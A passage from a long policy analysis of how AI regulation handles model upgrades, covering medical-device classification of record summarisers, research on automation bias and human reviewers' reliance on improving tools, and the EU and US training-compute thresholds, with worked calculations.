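The fourth criterion is a bigger problem. Suppose the record also contains a recent normal blood protein test, which makes myeloma less likely, and the summary leaves it out. The doctor would have to read the ninety pages to discover the omission. The FDA wants recommendations to rest on inputs that "do not omit material information", but a vendor that denies making a recommendation has little reason to show what supports the summary's suggestion.

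The program might be in a stronger regulatory position if it disclosed more. It could write "consider myeloma", link the four findings to their places in the record, cite a guideline, and list the results that count against myeloma. That would look more like a diagnosis, but a doctor could check it. The FDA's examples of enforcement discretion include a draft radiology summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation, based on clinical guidelines, for a professional to review and finalise.

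The setting matters too. If the vendor also markets the program to emergency departments, a doctor treating a patient with fever, falling blood pressure and new confusion may have no time to check the program's output. The agency treats software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as a device.

In the EU, the vendor would first argue that the program only organises records and has no medical purpose. If the vendor's documents showed that the program was meant to help doctors reach a diagnosis, Rule 11 would put it in class IIa at least. It could well be in class III, the highest class, because a wrong decision about cancer can cause irreversible harm. A single change of model could therefore move the program from no device class to class III. In class IIa or above, it would need assessment by a notified body and would count as high-risk under the AI Act.

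The US guidance does not require a vendor to reassess its program when it changes the model, whereas an authorised device would be subject to rules on later changes. The vendor of an unregulated summariser can ask the FDA whether its product is a device, and in March officials suggested two ways to do so. Both are voluntary, and a company that still thinks of its product as a summariser may see no reason to ask.

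## How people's reliance changes as a tool improves

The AI Act's test of material influence and the FDA's independent-review criterion both allow lighter regulation of tools whose output a person really checks. Neither rule expressly requires a new assessment after an upgrade. This matters if reviewers become less independent over time, and experiments suggest that they often do, although the evidence is more mixed than most warnings about rubber-stamping imply.

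### Justified reliance and automation bias

Relying more on a better tool is often sensible. A recruiter wastes time by rechecking every date that a dependable program has copied. Reliance becomes automation bias when people accept a wrong suggestion without making a check that would have revealed the error. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who trace this bias to limited attention. People are most likely to skip the check when they already have a lot to think about.

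To separate justified reliance from over-reliance, a researcher has to know what the person thought before seeing the advice, and who was right. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, use two rates, which can be called adoption and resistance:

$$\text{adoption} = \Pr(\text{switches to the tool's answer} \mid \text{person wrong, tool right})$$

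$$\text{resistance} = \Pr(\text{keeps own answer} \mid \text{person right, tool wrong})$$

An ideal reviewer would accept all of a tool's correct outputs (100% adoption) and reject all of its wrong ones (100% resistance). Someone who accepts everything has full adoption and no resistance, and someone who ignores the tool has the opposite. An upgrade that raises adoption benefits everyone. Regulators should worry about a fall in resistance, which a rise in overall accuracy can hide.

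### Recruiters with better and worse tools

The experiment in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* comes close to the CV summariser's setting. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 applicants to interview for a software job, judging them only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international skills survey that included maths scores, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Recruiters randomly got either no recommendations or those of a tool that was about 75%, about 85% or over 99% accurate, and they knew the tool's accuracy. The results below cover the last 32 applications, after a practice phase, and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The figures for time and correct decisions are the average without a tool plus each tool's estimated effect.

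| Tool's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Time per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | – | 20 seconds | 72% |
| About 75% | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| About 85% | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Over 99% | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

Recruiters clearly followed the better tools more often. The effect on effort is less simple than the paper's title suggests. Recruiters with the 85% tool spent about as long on each application as those with no tool, while those with the 75% tool took ten seconds longer. How often they clicked to open parts of an application hardly differed.

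Dell'Acqua also concludes that the weaker tool led to better decisions, but the evidence is thin. The gap between the two tools in yes-or-no accuracy could easily be chance (p = 0.52), and the gap on a ten-point scale that also counts recruiters' confidence is borderline significant (p = 0.05 to 0.06).

The table also shows that recruiters can rely on a tool badly without relying on it too much. Recruiters with the 85% tool would have been right about ten percentage points more often if they had accepted every recommendation. They rejected 26% of its recommendations although only about 15% were wrong, so they must have rejected many correct ones.

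Dell'Acqua explains the loss of effort with a small model. A recruiter sees the tool's signal and works out the probability $P$ that an applicant is good. A proper check costs effort $C$ and always gives the right answer, so it is worth making only when

$$C \le P \le 1 - C$$

With $C = 0.1$, the recruiter checks only when the signal leaves them between 10% and 90% sure that the applicant is good. A more precise tool leaves fewer applicants in that range. As the tool improves, final decisions in the model get worse at first, because imperfect advice replaces perfect checks, then get better again once the tool is nearly perfect. Assuming perfect checks is optimistic, since the real recruiters were right only 72% of the time on their own.

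In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (2024), Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues analysed data from 208 people who searched images for a letter T among similar shapes. A simulated tool drew a box around the supposed T and was right in 50% to 95% of images, depending on the group. People's overall accuracy rose with the tool's. However, people with the 95% tool were more likely than those with the 50% tool to accept a box around the wrong letter, although they could have spotted the error by looking inside the box. Each person in the 95% group saw only two errors of this kind. A larger follow-up, in which the tool's accuracy went no higher than 90%, found a similar tendency, but it was not statistically significant.

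When the tool missed a T completely, people found it less often than a separate group who worked without any tool. This is relevant to summaries, where the worst error may be leaving out a fact.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Most medical trials keep the tool's quality fixed and compare how doctors respond to right and wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a mid-2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically.

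Chanda and colleagues had 46 doctors working in dermatology answer each question alone, then look at a language model's answer with its sources and change their own if they wished. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Adoption was 64.3% and resistance 64.6%, so the doctors were far from accepting all of the model's answers.

But whether doctors resisted the model's wrong answers depended heavily on the citations. They kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support the model's wrong one, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one source did. These numbers are small, and the comparison wasn't randomised, because the doctors themselves judged which citations were supportive. The result still poses a difficulty for the FDA's independent-review criterion, because a stronger model will probably find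 relevant-looking sources more often, including for its remaining errors.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a more reassuring result from a trial with pathologists. Only 12 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings (0.2%) met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. The tool was wrong in just 120 readings, though, and only the harm rate among those, about one in ten, shows how well the pathologists resisted its errors.

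### When overrides fall from 20% to 2%

Suppose a recruiter reviews 1,000 recommendations, each to interview or reject someone. The tool is right 85% of the time. The recruiter overrides 200 recommendations, of which 120 were wrong and 80 were right. After an upgrade, the recruiter overrides only 20 and catches one in five of the tool's errors. The tool's recommendation used to stand in 80% of cases and now stands in 98%. What this does to errors depends on how good the new version is:

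| Per 1,000 applicants | Before (85% accurate) | After, if 90% | After, if 95% | After, if 97% | After, if 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's errors | 150 | 100 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Errors caught | 120 | 20 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Errors not caught | 30 | 80 | 40 | 24 | 8 |
| Good recommendations overturned | 80 | 0 | 10 | 14 | 18 |
| Wrong final outcomes | 110 | 80 | 50 | 38 | 26 |

If $e$ is the tool's error rate and $k$ the share of errors the recruiter catches, the number of uncaught errors among $N$ applicants is

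$$U = N \times e \times (1 - k)$$

Before the upgrade, the number of uncaught errors is $U = 1{,}000 \times 0.15 \times 0.2 = 30$. Afterwards, people miss 80% of the tool's errors ($1 - k = 0.8$), so $U$ falls below 30 only if the error rate $e$ is under 3.75%. An upgrade to 95% accuracy reduces the tool's errors by two thirds, from 150 to 50, but the number that people miss rises from 30 to 40.

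Applicants as a group are better off in every column, because the recruiter also overturns fewer good recommendations. A regulator who looked only at uncaught errors might block an upgrade that helps people. But the recruiter's review helps less as the tool improves. Before the upgrade, it cut wrong outcomes from 150 to 110. At 95% accuracy it corrects ten wrong outcomes and creates ten, and at 99% it does more harm than good. A vendor who still cited human review as a safeguard would be citing a step that no longer reduces wrong outcomes overall.

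An increase in applications can also cancel the gain from a more accurate tool. If a quicker process attracts three times as many applications, the 24 uncaught errors at 97% accuracy become 72. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) similarly calculates that harmful approvals rise by half if an agency's applications triple while its error rate halves. It also cites work by Bastani and Cachon showing that employers have to pay supervisors more to stay vigilant as an AI tool becomes more accurate.

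### Does the ability to check decline?

A reviewer might also lose the skill needed to find errors. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues that looked for this loss among 19 experienced doctors at four Polish colonoscopy centres. In the three months before the centres introduced an AI detection tool, the doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without the tool.

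The study wasn't randomised, and other things changed too. Zhou points out that it did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect detection. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired. Osmani also doubted that people with about 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. A change of habit could be nearly as bad as a loss of skill for a law that relies on a reviewer.

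A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of a detection tool. Among experienced doctors, the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Among less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the tool and was 36.3% after its removal, not significantly different from the rate before the tool. Some of the less experienced doctors did few procedures in the last phase.

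Training with AI may even improve people's own performance. In *Tool and Trainer* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, people who used AI only during training later averaged 71.0% on their own, against 67.8% for people who never had it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on skill after exposure to AI in only one study, the Polish one. There is considerably stronger evidence that people rely more on better tools than that they lose the ability to work without them.

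### Under-used advice and more active review

Some people hardly use good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave a language model to half of a group of 50 doctors. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% for doctors with the model and 74% for those without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes better results from a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues. AI improved diagnosis whether doctors saw its opinion first or second, though doctors using the AI were not clearly better than the AI alone.

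Judges can also resist a tool's advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in courts, reports that judges in one study followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and that participants in a laboratory study changed their predictions after algorithmic advice in only 7% of cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study in which Kentucky judges adjusted to a risk tool and then gradually returned to their earlier habits. An upgrade may therefore take years to affect decisions, or may never affect them.

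Employers can try to keep people checking a tool's work by asking them to decide before they see its answer. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, which found that face-matching performance fell steeply when the AI was wrong, cites preliminary evidence that this helps. It doesn't fully solve the problem. The doctors in the dermatology study answered first, but when the model was wrong, they still abandoned 17 of their 48 correct answers.

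Warnings may make people more alert. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of those warned said afterwards that they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of the rest. Designers can overestimate how much a clearer display helps. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) built one that helped people find an AI agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends changing the job itself by training reviewers on cases known to be wrong and making sure that overriding the tool doesn't hurt their careers when managers reward speed.

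### Measuring influence in use

Many of these findings come from artificial tasks, a weakness that *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) identifies across oversight research. An employer could learn more by measuring how its own reviewers work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests recording how long reviewers take to approve a proposal and how often they edit or reject one. It argues that if approval is a formality, the tool is more autonomous in practice than the written policy states.

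The override rate is the easiest figure to collect and the easiest to misread. As before, the tool changes $d \times r$ of decisions, where $d$ is how often it disagrees with the person's own judgement and $r$ how often the person then follows it. The override rate is $d \times (1 - r)$. With $d$ at 25% and $r$ at 20%, people override 20% of recommendations and the tool changes 5% of decisions. Overrides could then fall to 2% for either of two reasons:

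- The tool now agrees with people far more often. With $d$ at 2.5% and $r$ still at 20%, it changes only 0.5% of decisions.
- People now defer to it. With $d$ at 20% and $r$ at 90%, it changes 18%.

An inspector who saw only the fall from 20% to 2% couldn't tell whether influence had dropped by nine tenths or more than tripled. Counting overrides also leaves out other kinds of supervision. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced Claude Code users let it act without approval more often, but also interrupt it more often.

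Review time has a similar weakness, because faster review can also be more accurate. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who used an AI assistant to check court filings about debts were 24% to 34% faster and 5.3 percentage points more accurate. Visible checking is also weak evidence of effective review. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), the 36 participants ran tests and inspected an AI agent's output but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about as confident on tasks where people tended to miss the defect as on tasks where people tended to find it.

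Planting errors tests more directly whether reviewers resist bad advice. An employer inserts some wrong recommendations, counts how many the reviewers catch, and blocks the rest before they affect anyone. The result depends on whether the planted errors resemble real ones, and reviewers who expect a test may be unusually careful. The test also doesn't measure whether reviewers reject good advice. For version 3 of the CV summariser, a useful planted error would be a summary that leaves out relevant experience, such as an applicant's six years in hospital payroll. The employer could then see whether the recruiter opened the CV.

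None of these measures shows what people would have decided without the tool. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) dealt with this by running an assistant in some consultations but hiding its suggestions. When the assistant was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion gave the same diagnosis 55.8% of the time, while those who couldn't see it made the same mistake on their own 38.8% of the time. Only the 17-point difference can count as influence, and with 13 doctors and 260 consultations, even that could be chance (p = 0.09). An employer would need many more cases, and would have to withhold the tool from some recruiters to get them and repeat the test after each upgrade.

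## Thresholds based on training compute

Training compute is much easier to measure than a tool's influence on people, because it is a single number that a developer can estimate before the model exists. But it measures only the model, not the tool that a vendor builds on it. If the vendor of the CV summariser switches to a model trained with a hundred times more compute, that model's developer may have extra duties, such as testing it for dangerous capabilities, but the switch alone doesn't change the vendor's own category.

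### Counting the operations

For each token of training text, a computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, mostly weights.) It does about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For a dense language model, which uses all its parameters on every token, the total is therefore roughly

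$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

$$C \approx 6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, gives the same figure.

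The formula also appears in the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). One example model has 3.8 billion parameters and took $7.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP to train. Another has 600 million parameters but took $1.3 \times 10^{23}$, because its developer used eleven times as much text. Instead of using the formula, developers may multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. Either way, the Commission accepts an error of up to 30%, so a developer that reports $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP may have used slightly more than $10^{25}$.

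Deciding which operations to count is harder. As a general rule, the Commission wants providers to include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer has a model write 100 practice answers and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, unless the answers are publicly accessible. The count excludes compute used for safety tests, failed experiments and training a separate reward model, which scores answers during training.

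### Why legislators chose compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is currently the most suitable measure for finding general-purpose models that deserve regulators' attention. Researchers have found fairly regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and how well it predicts text. Models that predict text better tend to have broader capabilities. Compute is also easy to calculate, and a company that rents out chips could check a developer's figure without learning how the model works. Since large training runs are expensive, a high threshold mostly spares small companies.

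Compute is also harder to manipulate than intended purpose, because a developer that uses less compute generally gets a weaker model unless it has found a better training method.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, reached a similar conclusion. It calls compute the best available proxy for a model's capabilities before deployment. It also warns that the link has weakened, because developers now get more of their gains from methods other than pre-training, the initial training run on huge amounts of text.

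### The current thresholds

The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. Its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that neglect these duties.

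The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross $10^{25}$ FLOP, even if training hasn't started. It can argue that the model doesn't belong in the category, but its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't cite its safeguards as part of this argument, because the Commission considers that a model with strong safeguards still poses the risk.

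California, New York and Illinois set their thresholds ten times higher, at $10^{26}$ operations, and add a revenue test. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers above the compute threshold to publish certain information about new models, but only those with annual revenue over $500 million must publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue figure and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's law is similar and also takes effect at the start of 2027.

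These laws also count compute used after the first training run. California includes any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification that the developer makes. New York and Illinois largely followed California's approach, so a developer near the threshold would be wise to assume that they count the same later training. In the EU, Recital 111 mentions work done "prior to deployment", such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. The Commission goes further and treats everything the provider later does to the model as part of that model's life. It tells providers below the threshold to keep monitoring their total after release.

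For the original provider, small changes therefore add up. Suppose a developer releases a model trained with $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and then retrains it four times, using $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP each time. The fourth update brings the total to $1.02 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and triggers a notification, even if the model's name hasn't changed. This is one of the few triggers in AI law that a series of routine updates can set off. However, the first update could make the model much better without triggering a notification.

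### When another company modifies the model

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model may become the provider of the modified version. The Act doesn't say when, so the European Commission looks for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original model:

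$$\frac{C_{\text{mod}}}{C_{\text{orig}}} > \frac{1}{3}$$

If the company retrains all the parameters of a dense model, $6P$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out, so the test depends only on the amounts of text. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the training text is about 5.2 trillion tokens. If the CV summariser's vendor fine-tuned that model on 100 million tokens of applications, it would use about $2.4 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, roughly a fifty-thousandth of what the test requires.

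The Commission chose a fraction because training on the same extra text takes more compute for a larger model, and because it did not want to discourage work on small models. For large models, though, the fraction allows a great deal of retraining. A third of Llama's training compute is $1.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which is more than the $10^{25}$ at which the Act presumes systemic risk in a new model. A company that can neither find out nor estimate the original model's training compute has a much lower limit, which for a model with systemic risk is a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP, or about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$.

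The Commission admits that few modifications may currently meet the one-third test. Heim and Koessler found in 2024 that fine-tuning usually took about 1% of the compute used for pre-training, and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. Yet they cite estimates that fine-tuning and other improvements after pre-training can improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times more compute would. The test could therefore miss a very large gain in capability.

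The guidelines don't specify whether successive small modifications by another company add up. Suppose it fine-tunes a model three times, each time using 15% of the original compute. The test refers to compute used for "the modification", which suggests counting each round separately, and no round reaches the one-third threshold. But the rounds total 45%, and the Commission's broader question is whether the model has changed significantly. Adding the rounds together fits that purpose better, because otherwise a company could avoid the test by splitting one training run into three. The right approach is less clear if three different companies each add 15%, since the last one may know little about the other two.

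The two EU thresholds can also leave a gap. Suppose one company trains a model with $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and another trains it further with $2.5 \times 10^{24}$. The total is $1.05 \times 10^{25}$, which is over the threshold for systemic risk. But the second company used only 31% of the original compute, so it doesn't meet the one-third test, and the first company isn't responsible for changes it didn't make. On these figures alone, neither has to notify the Commission, so the crossing could go unnoticed. Because one third is only indicative, the Commission could still treat the second company as the provider.

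When a vendor fine-tunes a model through an API, the vendor supplies the examples, but the developer keeps the weights on its own servers. The Commission says control of the weights may help determine which of them modified the model, but leaves this to be decided case by case. If it was the developer, the compute counts toward the developer's running total, and the vendor has none to count.

### Better algorithms and data

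How quickly a compute threshold becomes outdated depends on how quickly training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of $g$ each year, then after $t$ years it is

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{g^t}$$

With $g = 3$, a capability that once took $10^{25}$ FLOP to train takes $10^{25}/27$, or about $3.7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, after three years. A developer could then train 27 models with that capability using the compute once needed for one, and each model would be far below the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

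A threefold annual fall in the compute required is a fairly common estimate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post revised in February 2026, collects one estimate of three times a year, another of about four, and a third that the required compute halves every eight months, or about 2.8 times a year. Other estimates are much higher. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, guesses 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* considers how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls once someone else has reached it, which is the rate that matters for a fixed threshold. It estimates about 20 times a year, with a range of 2 to 200.

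| Yearly fall in compute needed | Needed after one year (FLOP) | Needed after three years (FLOP) | Time until less than $10^{23}$ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | $5 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ | $3.7 \times 10^{23}$ | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | $10^{24}$ | $10^{22}$ | 2 years |
| 20 times | $5 \times 10^{23}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{21}$ | 1.5 years |

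The last column shows when a model with the original capability could fall below even the Commission's indicative threshold for general-purpose models. (Such a model would still be general-purpose if it was in fact able to do a wide range of tasks.)

The higher rows should be read with some scepticism. Ho describes the evidence as "pretty shoddy", because developers rarely disclose their compute and popular tests become too easy within a few years. One critic calculated that efficiency growth might be as much as nine times slower than an earlier paper of Ho's estimated. Some improvements also seem to help large training runs more than small ones. In one experiment, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$. If that pattern holds, the gains shrink as the required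 compute falls, so compounding a constant rate over several years exaggerates the fall.

But there are clear examples of the trend. Ho compares OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which was trained several years earlier with about the same compute. The newer model does substantially better on a broad test of knowledge, which suggests that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 2 to 5 each year. Ho thinks much of the progress comes from better training data rather than better algorithms. This distinction hardly matters for the threshold, because better data also lets a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations.

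### Distillation and reuse

Developers can also train a small model to imitate a large one, which is called distillation. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities and took 3% of that model's training compute. Both models were tiny by today's standards, but if the same ratio held for a model trained with $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, the smaller copy would need $1.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, well below the EU threshold.

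The Commission doesn't require the copy's developer to count the compute that went into the larger model. It does count the compute used to generate private training text, but that is comparatively cheap, because generating text takes only about two operations per parameter per token. If a model with 400 billion parameters wrote a trillion tokens, that would add

$$2 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times 10^{12} = 8 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

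or 8% of the threshold. Even with that addition, the total for the copy would be about $2.3 \times 10^{24}$.

There is a practical case for this rule, since a small company may not know how much compute a rival used to train the model it is imitating. Counting the larger model's compute in full would also put every small copy of a frontier model in the strictest category, including copies that can do little more than summarise emails. As a compromise, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation itself cost more than $5 million in compute. Legislators later amended the act to bring it closer to California's law.

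The Commission requires a developer that merges two existing models, or starts training from an existing model's weights, to count the compute that produced those weights. A developer that copies only a model's behaviour mostly doesn't have to count that model's compute, even though both approaches might produce models of similar ability.

### More computation for each answer

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites an estimate that letting a finished model use 10 times more compute on an answer can help as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training compute, though the gains often level off after a few such increases. Suppose a developer trains a model with $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and later lets it reason for ten times as long. On some tasks, it might then perform like a model trained with between $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ and $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. That whole range is above the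 EU threshold, but the model's official training compute would still be $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

None of the four laws counts the compute that customers use after release toward a model's training total. A rule based only on training compute therefore misses the rise in risk from longer reasoning. The same model can also perform quite differently for a customer who pays for an hour of reasoning than for one who pays for a few seconds, although its official compute count is the same for both.

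The count does include some of this compute if the developer uses it for training. According to Ord, OpenAI reportedly trained its o3 model on data from many runs of an earlier reasoning model, o1. In the EU, the compute used to generate such data counts unless the data is public. Whether a model crosses the threshold can therefore depend on how much reasoning compute the developer uses for training rather than for customers' requests.

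Long reasoning uses a lot of compute, which limits how much harm it can do at scale. Ord calculates that if each task takes 100 times as much compute, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. This would matter a lot to a vendor that summarises millions of CVs, but much less to someone who wants one very good answer about making a weapon. Ord expects longer reasoning to increase the number of models that are good enough for that kind of misuse.

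### Ordinary models above the threshold

A fixed threshold can also capture too many models. The compute used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. At that rate, compute grows 125-fold in three years, and a threshold that equaled the largest training run when legislators set it is by then less than 1% of the largest run. Chip performance per dollar has also grown by 49% a year since 2023, so the same number of operations costs about a third as much after three years, even if algorithms don't improve.

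By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that probably took at least $10^{25}$ FLOP to train, and 22 more that might have. One of them, xAI's Grok-3, took an estimated $4.6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, or 46 times the EU threshold. Another was the first version of Mistral Large, at $1.1 \times 10^{25}$, which is no longer among the most advanced models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above $10^{25}$ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above the American threshold of $10^{26}$. The paper treats its central forecasts as closer to a minimum because the database behind them leaves out some models.

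In April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure. The Commission had not committed to doing so, although its priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). The figure does not appear to have changed by early December.

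The Commission should lower the threshold if legislators are worried about a fixed danger, such as useful advice on making a pathogen, and raise it if they want to watch whichever models are most advanced. After three years of the trends above, with $g = 3$, a model needs only $3.7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to reach the capability that worried legislators, while the largest training runs have grown from $10^{25}$ to $1.25 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. A threshold still at $10^{25}$ FLOP is then 27 times too high to catch every model with that capability and 125 times too low to single out the leading models.

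The AI Act mostly supports raising the threshold. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the European Commission says this isn't a fixed level. The provider of a new model trained with $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP could therefore argue, with good reason, that its model doesn't belong in the category. But the provider has to prove this, and the Commission also has to spend time on each such argument.

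### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler answer many of these objections by using compute only as a first filter, after which test results decide which safeguards a developer needs. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer has to do extra testing, but the model is not banned. A rough measure is good enough as a first filter, provided regulators drop the requirements that turn out to be unnecessary.

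The argument is much weaker for models below the threshold, because the filter doesn't select them for testing. Under EU law, a model trained with less than $10^{25}$ FLOP can still count as having high-impact capabilities and belong in the strict category. The Commission can also designate such a model. But unless the Commission adopts further rules, a provider has to notify it only when a model meets a compute threshold. A small model that matched the best ones could therefore stay in the wrong category until someone outside the company noticed.

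Defenders of these thresholds can reply that most models below them are less capable than the leading ones. If a cheap model can do something worrying, a more expensive one could probably do it a year or two earlier, so regulators have had time to study the danger. This seems right for many risks, and is a good reason not to test every small model. It is less reassuring if the danger comes from how many people have the capability. If only five companies can train a dangerous model in its first year, regulators can talk to all of them, but they may not know who the companies are once five hundred can do so three years later.

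Training compute is also no longer a very reliable measure of which models are more capable. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less of it for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on training a smaller model further after pre-training. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended not counting training done after pre-training, partly because it used so little compute. Since then, Ord notes, xAI has reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training in Grok 4, so the EU's decision to count both now looks like the better choice. But Ord thinks the extra training did not improve Grok 4 very much, so a higher total doesn't guarantee a much better model.

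One proposed replacement is effective compute, which multiplies a model's actual compute by the efficiency gained since some starting date. In theory this keeps the threshold from becoming outdated, because the measure rises as algorithms improve. However, a regulator would have to choose a rate of efficiency growth. Suppose a developer uses $10^{24}$ FLOP three years after the starting date. If efficiency doubles each year, the model's effective compute is $8 \times 10^{24}$, just under the EU threshold. If efficiency triples each year, it is $2.7 \times 10^{25}$, and if efficiency grows tenfold, it is $10^{27}$. Researchers can't yet say which of these rates is closest, so the developer and the regulator could both cite credible studies and still disagree about whether the model crosses the threshold.

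Erben and colleagues would use compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. That would keep the regulator's workload steady, but a developer can't know before training whether its model will be among them, because its rivals don't publish their plans. Regulators would still have to turn the ranking into a compute threshold and revise it regularly. The revenue tests in the American laws keep the burden on companies that can afford it, but exempt small companies from the fullest duties, however capable their models are.

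Heim and Koessler also suggest combining compute with capability tests or with a model's number of users. Capability tests would deal most directly with powerful models trained with little compute, though somebody has to decide when to run them. Counting users would identify a different kind of risk. A model of only average ability might be used in hiring tools at thousands of employers, and a single flaw in it could deny the same applicant many interviews. But nobody knows how many users a model will have until it is on sale.

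## When an update counts as a new system under the EU AI Act

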